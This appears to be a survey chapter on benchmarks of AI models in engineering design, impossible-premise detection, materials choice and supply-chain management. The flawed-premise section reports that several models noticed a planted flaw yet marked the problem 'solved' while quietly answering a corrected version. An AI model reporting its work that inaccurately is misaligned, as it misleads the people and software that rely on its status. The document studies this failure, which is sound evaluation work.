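Scores fall when models have to design something, even when the whole problem fits in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues took the 43 Level 3 problems in EngiBench from mathematical modelling competitions and marked the answers out of 10. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 7.1, while the human answers averaged 8.7. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human answers were award-winning competition entries and the work of top students.

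One of the weaker answers was to a problem that asks how far a drum tilts when the eight people holding it level with ropes pull with different strengths or at different moments. The model used the right formula for torque but treated the drum as if it could move only in a flat plane. Another weaker answer was to a problem that asks for a radio schedule for weather stations whose messages get through 80 per cent of the time, with at least a 97 per cent chance of overall success. The model calculated the average number of reports that would arrive but not the chance of success. An average is often the wrong quantity in safety work, which is usually concerned with how bad things can get and how often.

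*Toward Engineering AGI*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, tests designs by simulation instead of human-style marking. Its benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine fields, from structures and robotics to computer chips. A model proposes a design, and a program simulates it and checks whether it meets every requirement. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall pass rate, at 34.4 per cent. The highest rate was 50 per cent on the 13 structural tasks and 28.6 per cent on the seven mechanical ones.

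EngDesign tasks are difficult because a change that satisfies one requirement can break another. For example, making a control system respond faster can make it overshoot its target. A typical prompt is about a page long, so the failures can't be explained by models overlooking a file in a large folder. The models were also inconsistent. Of the tasks that o3 passed at least once in three attempts, it passed 61 per cent on all three. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pass rates shouldn't be taken as current.

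### Whole projects

*Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (PLE; Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test, and it includes current models. A team at Google released it in October 2026. Its 85 tasks cover electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. In each one, an agent receives a request like those engineers get at work and a project folder of drawings, spreadsheets, reports and emails. The folder holds 61 files on average and as many as 207, including out-of-date revisions that the agent has to recognize and ignore. The agent can run code but has no internet access.

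In one task, a colleague asks the agent to check one section of a cost estimate against the plans before the colleague sends it to a broker. The agent must compare the estimate with three drainage sheets in a nine-sheet drawing set, apply the pricing rules, and write a memo with the corrected subtotal. In another, the agent gets a 3D model of a hall with 128 equipment cabinets and must route cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and sprinklers through the ceiling. Nothing can collide, every cabinet row must have what it needs, and the routes must stay short.

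Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish. For the other 41, engineers wrote a brief, an AI agent built the folder and the marking program, and engineers then checked the result and often made the task harder. Han and colleagues call these 41 tasks co-authored.

They tested 14 models, most of them in seven different harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it access to files and tools. Each combination tried every task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 in the harness Claude Code came first with 50.6 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 48.3. An attempt by the winner took 63 minutes and cost about $17 on average. Its scores varied widely between disciplines:

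| Discipline | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 18 | 69.9% |
| Electrical | 27 | 50.7% |
| Structural | 10 | 46.6% |
| Mechanical | 30 | 40.5% |
| All | 85 | 50.6% |

Scores also varied widely between tasks. The same configuration scored above 90 per cent on seven of the 85 tasks and below 50 per cent on 48, including two on which it scored zero in every run.

Skill at short problems did not carry over to projects. Qwen3 Coder, an open model from Alibaba, solved 21 of the 33 FEM-Bench tasks in a single run, but its best score on PLE was 6.2 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, solved 16 of the FEM-Bench tasks and scored less than 1 per cent on PLE. Part of the reason may be that older models had little training in long tasks that use tools, which would be a different weakness from being bad at engineering. Either way, a firm that chooses a model by its results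 on textbook questions could badly misjudge how well it will do on a project.

Newer models are much better at this work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14.2 per cent on PLE, and its Gemini 4 Argon scored 43.2 per cent. Any PLE score may be out of date within months.

### How the design score works

For the tasks that engineers wrote themselves, Han and colleagues used a rubric, a list of yes-or-no checks with a weight for each. An example is whether the memo gives the corrected subtotal as $1,303,717.70. A rubric like this has a drawback in design work. Two wiring plans can pass every check even though one costs 20 per cent more to install. Most co-authored tasks therefore use a formula that also rewards a better design:

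s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

The score s runs from 0 to 1. The marking program checks each design against a set of constraints, which range from building-code limits to file formats, and p is the share of these that the design meets. Some are hard constraints, meaning safety or feasibility requirements that a design must meet. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise.

O′ measures how good the design is, usually by cost. Suppose that no compliant design could possibly cost less than $100,000, and that a plain design, which meets every constraint without any attempt to save money, costs $160,000. The agent's design costs $120,000. Han and colleagues first divide the minimum by the cost of each design, which gives O = 100/120 = 0.83 for the agent and O_naive = 100/160 = 0.625 for the plain design. Then they calculate how far the agent got from the plain design towards the minimum:

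O′ = (O − O_naive) / (1 − O_naive) = (0.83 − 0.625) / 0.375 ≈ 0.56

A result below 0 counts as 0. The plain design itself gets O′ = 0. With these costs, the formula gives:

| Design | p | G | O′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets everything, costs $120,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Meets 91% of constraints, including every hard one, costs $120,000 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Meets everything, costs $160,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
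| Meets 91% of constraints but breaks a hard one, costs $120,000 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.364 |

G multiplies O′, so a design that breaks a hard constraint gets no credit for being cheap. Without that rule, an agent could raise its score by leaving out steel that the structure needs.

The formula still penalizes unsafe or unworkable designs too lightly. A design that breaks a hard constraint scores 0.364, only slightly less than the 0.40 for a plain design that an engineer could actually build, though most clients would much prefer the plain one. A PLE score alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the designs are safe.

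### 91 per cent and 41 per cent

Han and colleagues report that, on co-authored tasks, the designs and other items Claude Opus 5.5 produced in Claude Code met 91 per cent of their constraints on average. Only 41.3 per cent of the items met every hard constraint.

The two figures are compatible because a design has to pass many checks at once, so an agent that gets nearly everything right can still produce mostly unacceptable designs. For example, if a design has nine hard constraints and an agent meets each one 91 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all nine only 43 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, because real errors tend to cluster and the 91 per cent covers soft constraints, such as documentation, as well as hard ones.

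A reviewer should care more about the 41 per cent than the 91 per cent, because a roof can fail if one joist can't carry the snow that drifts against a wall, even if the other 29 entries are correct. A high share of correct entries can even be harmful, because a reviewer who keeps finding correct entries may reasonably start trusting the rest.

Spot checks are a poor way to catch the few constraints a design fails to meet. Co-authored tasks with constraints have about 30 each, so a design that meets 91 per cent of them fails about three. A reviewer who checks five of the 30 at random will miss all three failures 57 per cent of the time. If the design fails only one constraint, the reviewer will miss it 83 per cent of the time. Listing the hard constraints and checking every one is more reliable.

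A design that breaks a hard constraint isn't necessarily dangerous. Hard constraints cover feasibility as well as safety, and a pipe that runs through a cable tray is more likely to delay a project than to hurt anyone. Han and colleagues don't report how many of the failures involved safety.

Under the scoring formula, meeting 91 per cent of constraints earns 0.4 × 0.91, or about 36 points out of 100. The configuration averaged 48 points on co-authored tasks, so about three-quarters of its score came from credit that a design gets whether or not it is safe. This is approximate because four of the 41 tasks use other scoring rules.

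### Different results from the same request

Average scores over the whole benchmark varied little between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.0, 49.3 and 50.6 per cent in its three runs in Claude Code. Scores on individual tasks varied much more. Across the seven harnesses, the gap between the model's best and worst runs on a task averaged 15.4 points, and it was 30 points or more in 105 of 595 cases.

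An engineer with one project gets the result of a single run, which can differ widely from the stable average. Running an agent several times and comparing the outputs could therefore help, since a disagreement means that at least one output is wrong or that the request allows more than one answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that an output is correct, because a model can be wrong on every run. All three leading models got the geometric stiffness matrix wrong in all five attempts.

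### What the scores mean for ordinary work

The benchmark is meant to be difficult, so a score of 50.6 per cent does not mean that a model gets half of an engineer's everyday work wrong. Before engineers reviewed the co-authored tasks, another agent, running Claude Opus 5, tried to solve each one, usually three times. If its average score was above a set limit, the agent that built the task made it harder and the process started again. This procedure keeps out the routine jobs that models handle well, and it probably lowers Claude Opus 5's own score compared with those of other models.

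That selection can't explain the whole result. The 44 tasks that engineers wrote themselves didn't go through it, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 53.1 per cent on them. However, engineers who know they are writing a test may still choose awkward problems.

The comparison between disciplines is less reliable. There are only ten structural tasks, so a change from 0 to 100 per cent on one of them would move the structural average by ten points. An agent had also made all ten of these co-authored tasks harder, but not all of the tasks in the other disciplines. The table is therefore weak evidence that models are worse at structural tasks than at civil engineering tasks.

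Claude Opus 5.5 also marked the rubrics, including those for its own work. Han and colleagues checked its marking by having other models mark the same answers. Gemini 4 Argon agreed with 95.5 per cent of the verdicts, and Claude Code remained the best harness for Claude Opus 5.5 under every judge. They found some favouritism. When Gemini 4 Argon did the marking, its own score on the rubric tasks rose by 2.3 points more than that of Claude Opus 5.5. An effect of that size doesn't change the overall findings, but GPT-6 Astra finished only 2.3 points behind the winner, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

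The biggest gap is that Han and colleagues don't report how licensed engineers would score on the same tasks with the same files and marking. Full marks may be impossible on some co-authored tasks, because the formula uses a minimum cost that no compliant design can beat and perhaps none can reach. The models would have a long way to go if experienced engineers averaged 90 per cent, but if engineers averaged 60, the models' scores would reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as the models' ability.

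The benchmark also doesn't measure how long it takes to fix a faulty design. A package costs about $17 and takes an hour of computing, so even a flawed one could be worth using if an engineer could find and fix its errors faster than they could do the design from scratch. To test this fairly, researchers could give some engineers the agent's package and others only the project folder, then compare how long each group took and how many hard constraints their final designs violated.

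## Do models notice when an engineering problem is physically impossible?

Nearly all the tests in the previous section used physically possible problems. On a real job, a data error can make a problem impossible, such as when someone types a load of 90 kilonewtons instead of 9 or copies a gauge reading with the wrong sign. A flawed premise is a stated fact or assumption that makes the problem as posed physically impossible. Suppose a beam collapses at 70 kilonewtons, and the problem is to find the stresses that remain in it after someone loads it to 90 and removes the load. A formula may still produce a number, but the number is meaningless because the beam would have collapsed before the load reached 90.

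*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that leading models solve a broad range of well-defined physics questions almost perfectly. But somebody has already made sure that the facts in a well-defined question are consistent, so this skill doesn't show whether a model will flag a physically impossible problem.

### A beam on a bed that pushes but never pulls

In the most direct test, Yang and Wang (2026, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a flawed version that differs in one piece of data or one premise. There are five kinds of flaw: a load above a beam's collapse load, a test speed at which a turbine disk would burst, a strip too shallow to snap through, a disk described as tight on its shaft after a test that would have loosened it, and a gauge reading that contradicts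 the mechanics. Two independent methods had to agree on every answer to one part in a million. For three of the five kinds, a third-party structural program also confirmed every flaw.

The gauge problem is the easiest to picture. A beam 7.8 metres long rests on a bed, with a load of 130 kilonewtons 3.7 metres from its left end and 510 kilonewtons at 6.2 metres. The bed pushes up harder the further the beam sinks into it, but it can't pull the beam down. If w is how far a point on the beam sinks and k is the stiffness of the bed, the upward push per metre is:

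p = kw where w > 0, and p = 0 where w ≤ 0

The heavy load pushes the right-hand part down, and the left 2.15 metres rise off the bed, much as one end of a plank on soft ground rises when someone steps on the other. The left end should lift 3.49 millimetres, which is what a dial gauge there shows in the valid version. The flawed version changes only that reading, to 2.84 millimetres downward. With the given stiffness, the new reading would mean the bed was pushing up on the left end with about 86 kilonewtons per metre, although the other data imply that the end isn't touching the bed.

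The prompt asked the models to solve the problem and did not warn them about flaws. Each reply had to finish with a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". Four models handled the reading in four ways:

| Model | Status | Treatment of the gauge reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | cannot solve | Calculated about 3.49 mm of uplift and said the reading contradicts it |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | solved | Said the reading is inconsistent, set it aside and gave the answers for the lifted beam |
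| Claude Sonnet 5 | solved | Said the reading "directly confirms the left end remains in contact" |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | solved | Took the reading as the movement of the end and built its answers on it |

Yang and Wang count a reply as a rejection only if its status is "cannot solve" or it withholds a required answer, so only GPT-6-Astra rejected this problem. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), an earlier benchmark of flawed premises, checks only whether the output identifies the flaw and explains it clearly. Claude Fable 5.1 would probably pass that test.

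An engineer who reads Claude Fable 5.1's whole reply learns about the conflict. But the calculation sets the gauge reading aside, which assumes without evidence that the gauge is wrong. On a real site, the gauge could be right and the loads wrong, or the ground could behave differently from the idealized bed, and the answers would then not describe the actual beam.

### Solving and rejecting don't always go together

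Models also solved 25 separate valid problems of the same five kinds. The results for eight of the 14 were:

| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Flawed problems rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |

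Models that solved more valid problems also tended to reject more flawed ones. The rank correlation across all 14 models was 0.70, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But Claude Opus 4.8 solved more valid problems than GPT-5.5 and rejected only a quarter as many flawed ones. Lack of skill doesn't explain most of its misses, because it solved the valid version in 25 of the 30 pairs but rejected the flawed version in only five of those 25.

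A model's rejections are useful only if it also accepts valid problems. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 valid ones, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand. The other 13 models rarely did this. They rejected flawed problems 279 times and named the planted flaw in 275 of those rejections.

Even the strongest models miss some flawed problems, despite the three perfect scores. Yang and Wang also used 20 pairs of more standard problems, each on a single topic. One problem in each pair had a flaw, such as missing data or a structure that can't carry any load. The seven models that had solved at least 22 of the 25 harder problems rejected the flawed one in 97 of 140 attempts. In 25 of the 43 misses, the reply neither checked the flawed premise nor mentioned it. When instructed to check the problem first and given "flawed" as a possible status,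 the same models rejected 135 of 140 and wrongly rejected only two valid problems.

### When the text states the flaw and the status is "solved"

Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed problems in their first runs. The model stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 of them it answered a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". Eight of the 11 were gauge problems, where the model disregarded the reading. In two others, Claude Opus 5 used the largest load the beam could carry instead of the impossible one. In the twelfth reply, the model gave a bending moment that the beam could not have in any possible state.

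These three models therefore noticed all 90 flaws and reported 78 of them in a form that software could act on. A program that sends problems to a model often reads only the structured fields at the end of the reply. If it reads only the status field, it will treat the other 12 cases as solved and pass their numbers on to the next calculation or drawing. Six of the 11 corrections also appeared in the field for the model's reasons, but the other five appeared only in the prose.

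Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses. In 5 of those 8, it made a worse kind of error by still giving numbers for the impossible state, such as the bending moment left in a beam after a load the beam could never have carried.

A similar gap appears outside mechanics. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes training models to decline questions that lack necessary information. One trained model detected the missing information in 77.8 per cent of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6 per cent.

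### Changing the reply options

"Cannot solve" is an awkward label for a model that can do the calculation and has found that the problem is wrong. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with "flawed" in its place, and asked them to name the type of defect and explain it. They didn't tell the models to look for flaws. In the table, each cell gives the result with "cannot solve" and then with "flawed":

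| Model | Pairs | Flawed version rejected | Valid version solved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new wording raised the rejection rate for flawed problems to nearly 100 per cent, but three of the four models solved fewer valid problems. Only part of this loss came from wrongly calling valid problems flawed. Claude Opus 4.8 solved five fewer valid problems and made two such mistakes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer and made none. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected most flawed problems, got no overall benefit from the change. A firm that adopts the new wording should therefore retest its models on valid problems too.

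Claude Opus 5's results with the original options also changed in the retest. It had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but about a day later, with the same prompts, it rejected 12. The provider may have changed the model, or its results may vary more than the three earlier runs showed. Either way, one good test result doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way later.

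### Asking only whether the design is possible

A model can recognise that a load exceeds the limit and still accept it, so inaccurate calculation is unlikely to explain why models accept impossible loads. Yang and Wang (2026), in a follow-up titled *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, set loads and speeds at chosen distances from the point of collapse or bursting. For a stated load d and a collapse load c, the distance is m = d/c − 1. One beam would collapse at 1.701 times its basic load, and the problem specified 2.211 times, which is 30 per cent above the collapse load. Claude Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, but still gave a bending moment and reported "solved".

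When asked separately for only the limit, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash typically came within about 0.014 per cent of the correct value. Yet out of 20 impossible beams, they rejected 1, 0 and 2 respectively. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected every impossible beam and disk, including some only 0.01 per cent past the limit, and didn't reject any valid ones.

Having to give a single status for the whole problem may also have discouraged models from rejecting impossible problems, but Claude Opus 5's results don't support this explanation. The beam problems asked for four quantities, and only one became meaningless past the point of collapse, so answering "cannot solve" meant discarding three good answers. If that discouraged rejection, models should have rejected fewer problems when more good answers were at stake. Claude Opus 5 rejected more, rising from 14 of 20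 with no other answers at stake to 18 of 20 with three.

Asking a narrower question made the clearest difference. Claude Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when asked for a full answer. When asked only whether a design could reach the stated load or speed without collapsing or bursting, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all 40 valid ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 6 of 20 impossible beams in full answers and none when asked the narrower question.

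Yang and Wang suggest that software could ask the yes-or-no question before accepting a full answer, but say the benefit still needs testing. The question is a strong hint, because it names the exact limit the design breaks. On a real project, nobody knows in advance which of dozens of facts is wrong, so a firm would need a list of such questions for each type of job. The list would miss any flaw its writers hadn't thought of.

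Other changes to the prompt had mixed results. Allowing a separate status for each quantity raised Claude Opus 5's rejections from 3 to 14 of the 20 original beams. On new disks, however, it did worse with separate statuses than with a clearly worded single one. Another prompt set a penalty of nine points for a wrong answer and a reward of one point for a right one. With that prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, but Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 valid beams.

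### How far the results reach

Both studies are preprints by the same two researchers, so the findings need independent replication. The original study's 30 pairs are six variants of each of five designs, and eight of the 12 misses by the three recent models come from the gauge problem. AI raters decided whether a reply had stated the flaw, and no human expert checked their labels. The claim that the models answered a corrected problem is better supported, because numerical comparisons also back it.

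The researchers later found that the stated load or speed in the original study was often enough to tell the flawed problems from the valid ones, without any mechanics. A model could have rejected a problem just because a number looked unusual. The follow-up removed this clue, and the strongest models still rejected almost all the flawed problems, so the clue probably doesn't explain their high scores.

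The models in the original study had no tools, whereas an engineering firm would often connect them to a solver. However, tools may not help much with this failure. In the follow-up, access to Python made no detectable difference to how often Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 rejected flawed problems. Claude Opus 5 accepted 28 flawed problems when it had Python, and in 22 of them its own code had printed a limit below the load or speed stated in the problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models as agents. They acted correctly in 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act, but held back in only 59.1 per cent of the tasks where they should not.

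Researchers planted all of these flaws, so the results don't show how often impossible data occur in practice or how often a model would fail to flag them. They also don't cover data that are wrong but possible, such as the understated delivery time for the pump seals in the first section, which contradicts nothing else in the problem.

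## How well do models choose materials and manage supply chains?

Like the pump-seal order, material choices and supply plans often go wrong because they depend on facts the person asking may not think to mention, such as which metal a part will touch, how hot a container gets in the sun, or how long a port will stay blocked.

The evidence on materials is thin. The studies below date from 2024 and measure how closely models agree with experts' ratings. The evidence on inventory is newer and more mixed. In a simulation published in October 2026, one of five models beat a standard ordering rule by a wide margin, and the other four did worse than the rule.

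### A light, stiff beam in salt water

Engineers often narrow down materials with an index, a single number that ranks materials for one job. Suppose a beam of fixed length has to reach a set stiffness at the lowest possible weight, and the designer can choose the area A of its solid square cross-section. The beam's stiffness is proportional to EI, where E is the stiffness of the material and I is A²/12 for a square. To keep EA² constant, A has to be proportional to 1/√E. The mass is proportional to the density ρ times A, so:

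mass ∝ ρ/√E

The lightest beam therefore uses the material with the highest √E/ρ:

| | E (GPa) | ρ (t/m³) | √E/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 70 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Steel | 210 | 7.85 | 1.85 |

For the same stiffness, an aluminium beam weighs about 60 per cent as much as a steel one but must be about 32 per cent wider and deeper. The index is therefore no use if the beam must fit an opening sized for steel.

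Suppose someone bolts the aluminium beam to a carbon steel frame on a jetty, where seawater wets the joint. Two different metals that touch in salt water act as a battery, and the more reactive one, here the aluminium, corrodes faster than it would alone. This is called galvanic corrosion. Offshore operators use it to protect steel platforms by attaching blocks of aluminium alloy, which corrode instead of the steel. A beam that loses metal around its bolts can fail there even if it has a good index, so painted steel may be the better choice. The designer could also keep the aluminium and insulate the joint with plastic sleeves and washers, provided that somebody maintains them.

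The relative size of the two metal parts also matters. Small aluminium rivets in a large steel plate corrode quickly because all the corrosion is concentrated in very little metal. Small stainless steel bolts in a large aluminium plate usually do less damage.

Textbooks cover all of this, and a model could probably explain it well if asked. But someone who asks whether steel or aluminium is better for a light, stiff beam hasn't mentioned the frame or the seawater, so the model has to bring them up unprompted. Models don't reliably include information they can give when asked directly, at least when listing the properties of abstract words.

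### Agreement with experts

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection* (Grandi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, Mixtral and MechGPT, which had extra training on the mechanics of materials, with 136 people who had experience choosing materials. The questions combined four products (a kitchen utensil grip, a spacecraft component, an underwater component and a sports helmet) with four requirements (light, strong, heat resistant and corrosion resistant). For each of the 16 combinations, people and models scored nine materials from 0 to 10.

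On average, a model's score was about 3 points away from an individual expert's. But the experts also disagreed with one another, and their scores for every material ranged from 0 to 10 across the scenarios. If experts' answers to one question had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, two experts picked at random would differ by about 2.8 points on average, so a model that was 3 points away would be nearly as close to an expert as another expert would be.

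More worryingly, Grandi and colleagues conclude that the models' scores depended more on the material, and less on the design, than the experts' did. Mixtral gave titanium a 9 in almost every scenario, whether the part was for a spacecraft or a kitchen. This suggests the models may do poorly on problems like the jetty, where what the aluminium touches matters more than its general merits.

GPT-4 may have had the better answer in some of its largest disagreements with the experts. It scored rubbery materials 6.2 points higher than they did for a lightweight utensil grip, and rubbery grips are common on kitchen tools. It scored steel 4.6 points lower for a lightweight sports helmet, and steel is heavy. But it also scored wood 5.5 points higher for a lightweight underwater component, which is hard to defend.

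Jain, Grandi and colleagues (2024) published survey ratings of this kind as *MSEval*, a dataset for testing other models. They acknowledge that it leaves out project constraints, regulations and economic conditions, and that it doesn't distinguish between alloys. It therefore can't show whether a model would pick the right stainless steel for the seaside bolts in the first section. The underwater question also doesn't say what the component touches, so it can't test whether a model accounts for galvanic corrosion.

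A more useful test would give models pairs of requests that differ in one fact, such as whether the frame is steel or aluminium, and check whether the recommendation changes when it should. A third version of each request could leave out the fact to check whether the model asks about it. Current models would need separate testing, since all three models in the 2024 study are more than two years old.

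### When to reorder

For the pump seals, the manager simply chose a reserve of 60. Planners can also calculate the reserve from how much demand varies. Let μ be the average daily demand, σ the standard deviation of daily demand, and L the lead time, which is the number of days between placing an order and receiving it. A planner should reorder when stock falls to:

R = μL + zσ√L

The first term is the expected demand during the wait, and the second is the safety margin. The margin grows with √L rather than L because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. The planner chooses z according to how much risk of running out is acceptable. If demand follows a bell curve, then with z = 1.65 the stock should last until the delivery about 95 per cent of the time.

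For a product that sells 100 units a day with a standard deviation of 20:

| Lead time | Expected demand | Safety margin | Reorder point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 900 | 1.65 × 20 × 3 = 99 | 999 |
| 25 days | 2,500 | 1.65 × 20 × 5 = 165 | 2,665 |

Suppose a warehouse sells 100 units a day, and a model finds a lead time of 9 days in last year's contract, but ships now take a longer route and need 25. The model correctly calculates, from the old lead time, that the warehouse should reorder when stock falls to 999 units, including a safety margin of 99. The stock runs out about ten days after the order, the shelf stays empty for another 15, and the warehouse misses about 1,500 sales. The safety margin barely helps, because the wrong lead time left out 1,600 units of demand.

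If deliveries are irregular, the planner can include the standard deviation of the lead time, σ_L:

R = μL + z√(Lσ² + μ²σ_L²)

If the lead time averages 9 days, allowing for a standard deviation of 2 days raises the reorder point from 999 to about 1,245. The extra stock helps with ordinary delays, but not when the average lead time is out of date.

### Better than students, but erratic

Models can beat people at managing stock, at least in the Beer Game, a well-known classroom exercise. Its four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next player up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Players pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill. Small changes in customer demand often become huge swings at the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip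 effect.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. With no special set-up, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33 per cent and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, cut them by 77 per cent. The best configuration cut them by 80 per cent.

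These averages hide large differences between runs. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times under the same conditions:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

A company could easily get one of the expensive runs. Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't fix this. Long and colleagues attribute the instability to the model lacking a sound ordering policy and repeating errors such as ignoring stock already on its way. More samples from the same model reproduce those errors.

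A spending limit worked better. It stopped agents from placing enormous orders after running out of stock, and cut total costs by 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, but only 3 per cent for Qwen-3 4B, which was already much steadier. When costs for the whole chain were available as feedback, further training improved reliability the most.

Students may be a fair substitute for managers in the Beer Game, since earlier research cited by Long and colleagues found that the two groups get similar results. But people are bad at this game, and many forget to count the beer they have already ordered. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as inventory managers showed biases like those of people, to varying degrees. A company with a reorder formula in its software should compare a model with that formula rather than with students.

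### Standard rules are harder to beat

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with a rule-based program. Each agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and no stock. Products took about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and moving them to a machine cost 35 yuan per machine per day. Much of the demand model came from a real vending company's sales records. The rule-based program set stock targets from recent sales, allowed for the lead time and refilled the machines weekly.

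| | Final cash and stock (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Rule-based program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule in all three of its runs, and no other model beat the rule in any run. This is good evidence that a current model can outperform a standard method, although all the runs used one simulated world and a better-tuned rule might have narrowed the gap. Based on Shi and colleagues' figures, each GPT-6.1 Sol run cost roughly $240 in model fees, while the rule costs almost nothing to run.

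Several of the failures came from treating stock in the warehouse as if it were available to customers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted only 0.16 per cent of its stock, but on an average day a quarter of its machines were empty, often while the warehouse held products that could have filled them. In one run, Kimi K3 read that the warehouse held 4,701 units and tried to restock seven machines. The simulator rejected all 49 transfers because there weren't enough of the particular products requested. In another run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that hadn't sold for weeks, although it already had 2,158. These individual cases don't show how common such mistakes are.

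GPT-6.1 Sol won even though it set prices worse than any other model. Shi and colleagues estimate that its pricing cost it about 30 yuan of profit per machine per day, while every other model lost less than 5. But it chose products well and kept its machines 89 per cent full on average.

### Noticing a blocked port is not enough

A model that runs out of stock may have missed a supply disruption, or it may have noticed the disruption and responded badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) distinguishes between these two failures. In its simulation, a model manages an electronics importer for 26 weeks and must explain every order in writing. Ports get congested, suppliers fail and a canal closes, but the model sees only signs of these events, such as longer waits for a berth. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit, and each unit of unmet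 demand costs $20.

Deb and Krishnan compared the models with two other programs. One uses the reorder formula, with weeks in place of days, to keep stock and incoming orders topped up to about 93 units, and ignores all signs of trouble. The other uses the same signs the models see to calculate how likely each hidden problem is, then picks the order with the lowest expected cost. A model's skill score is:

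skill = (C_rule − C_model) / (C_rule − C_best)

C is the total cost, and "best" refers to the program that calculates probabilities. In one scenario, the rule cost $9,101, Claude Sonnet 5 cost $8,539 and the other program cost $6,932, so Claude Sonnet 5 scored 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means that the model cost more than the rule. Each model played 50 scenarios:

| Model | Disruptions noticed | Average skill | Scenarios in which it beat the rule |
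|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 |

All four models detected most disruptions, usually within a week, but two of them did worse on average than a rule that didn't account for disruptions.

In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified that the port was congested but still planned with an outdated lead time. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, yet it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit, though these were held up by the congestion. The stockout lasted four weeks and cost $660 to $823 a week. Orders placed during the blockage would have arrived as the port cleared.

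DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when a canal closed for two weeks. It paid for air freight and ordered 80 units, although demand was about 20 a week and 117 units were already on their way. The importer was still paying to hold the extra stock after the canal reopened.

The comparison with the better program is somewhat unfair, because that program was given the true probabilities of each kind of disruption, while the models were given only a description in words. This doesn't explain why the models lost to the simple rule. Deb and Krishnan also ran each model only once per scenario, so the individual results are less reliable than the averages.

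### Eggs without a stove

Models make a wider range of mistakes in experiments with real shops. These include physical errors, where a plan fails because of how goods, equipment or deliveries behave, and commercial errors, where the plan could be carried out but would lose money or break the law.

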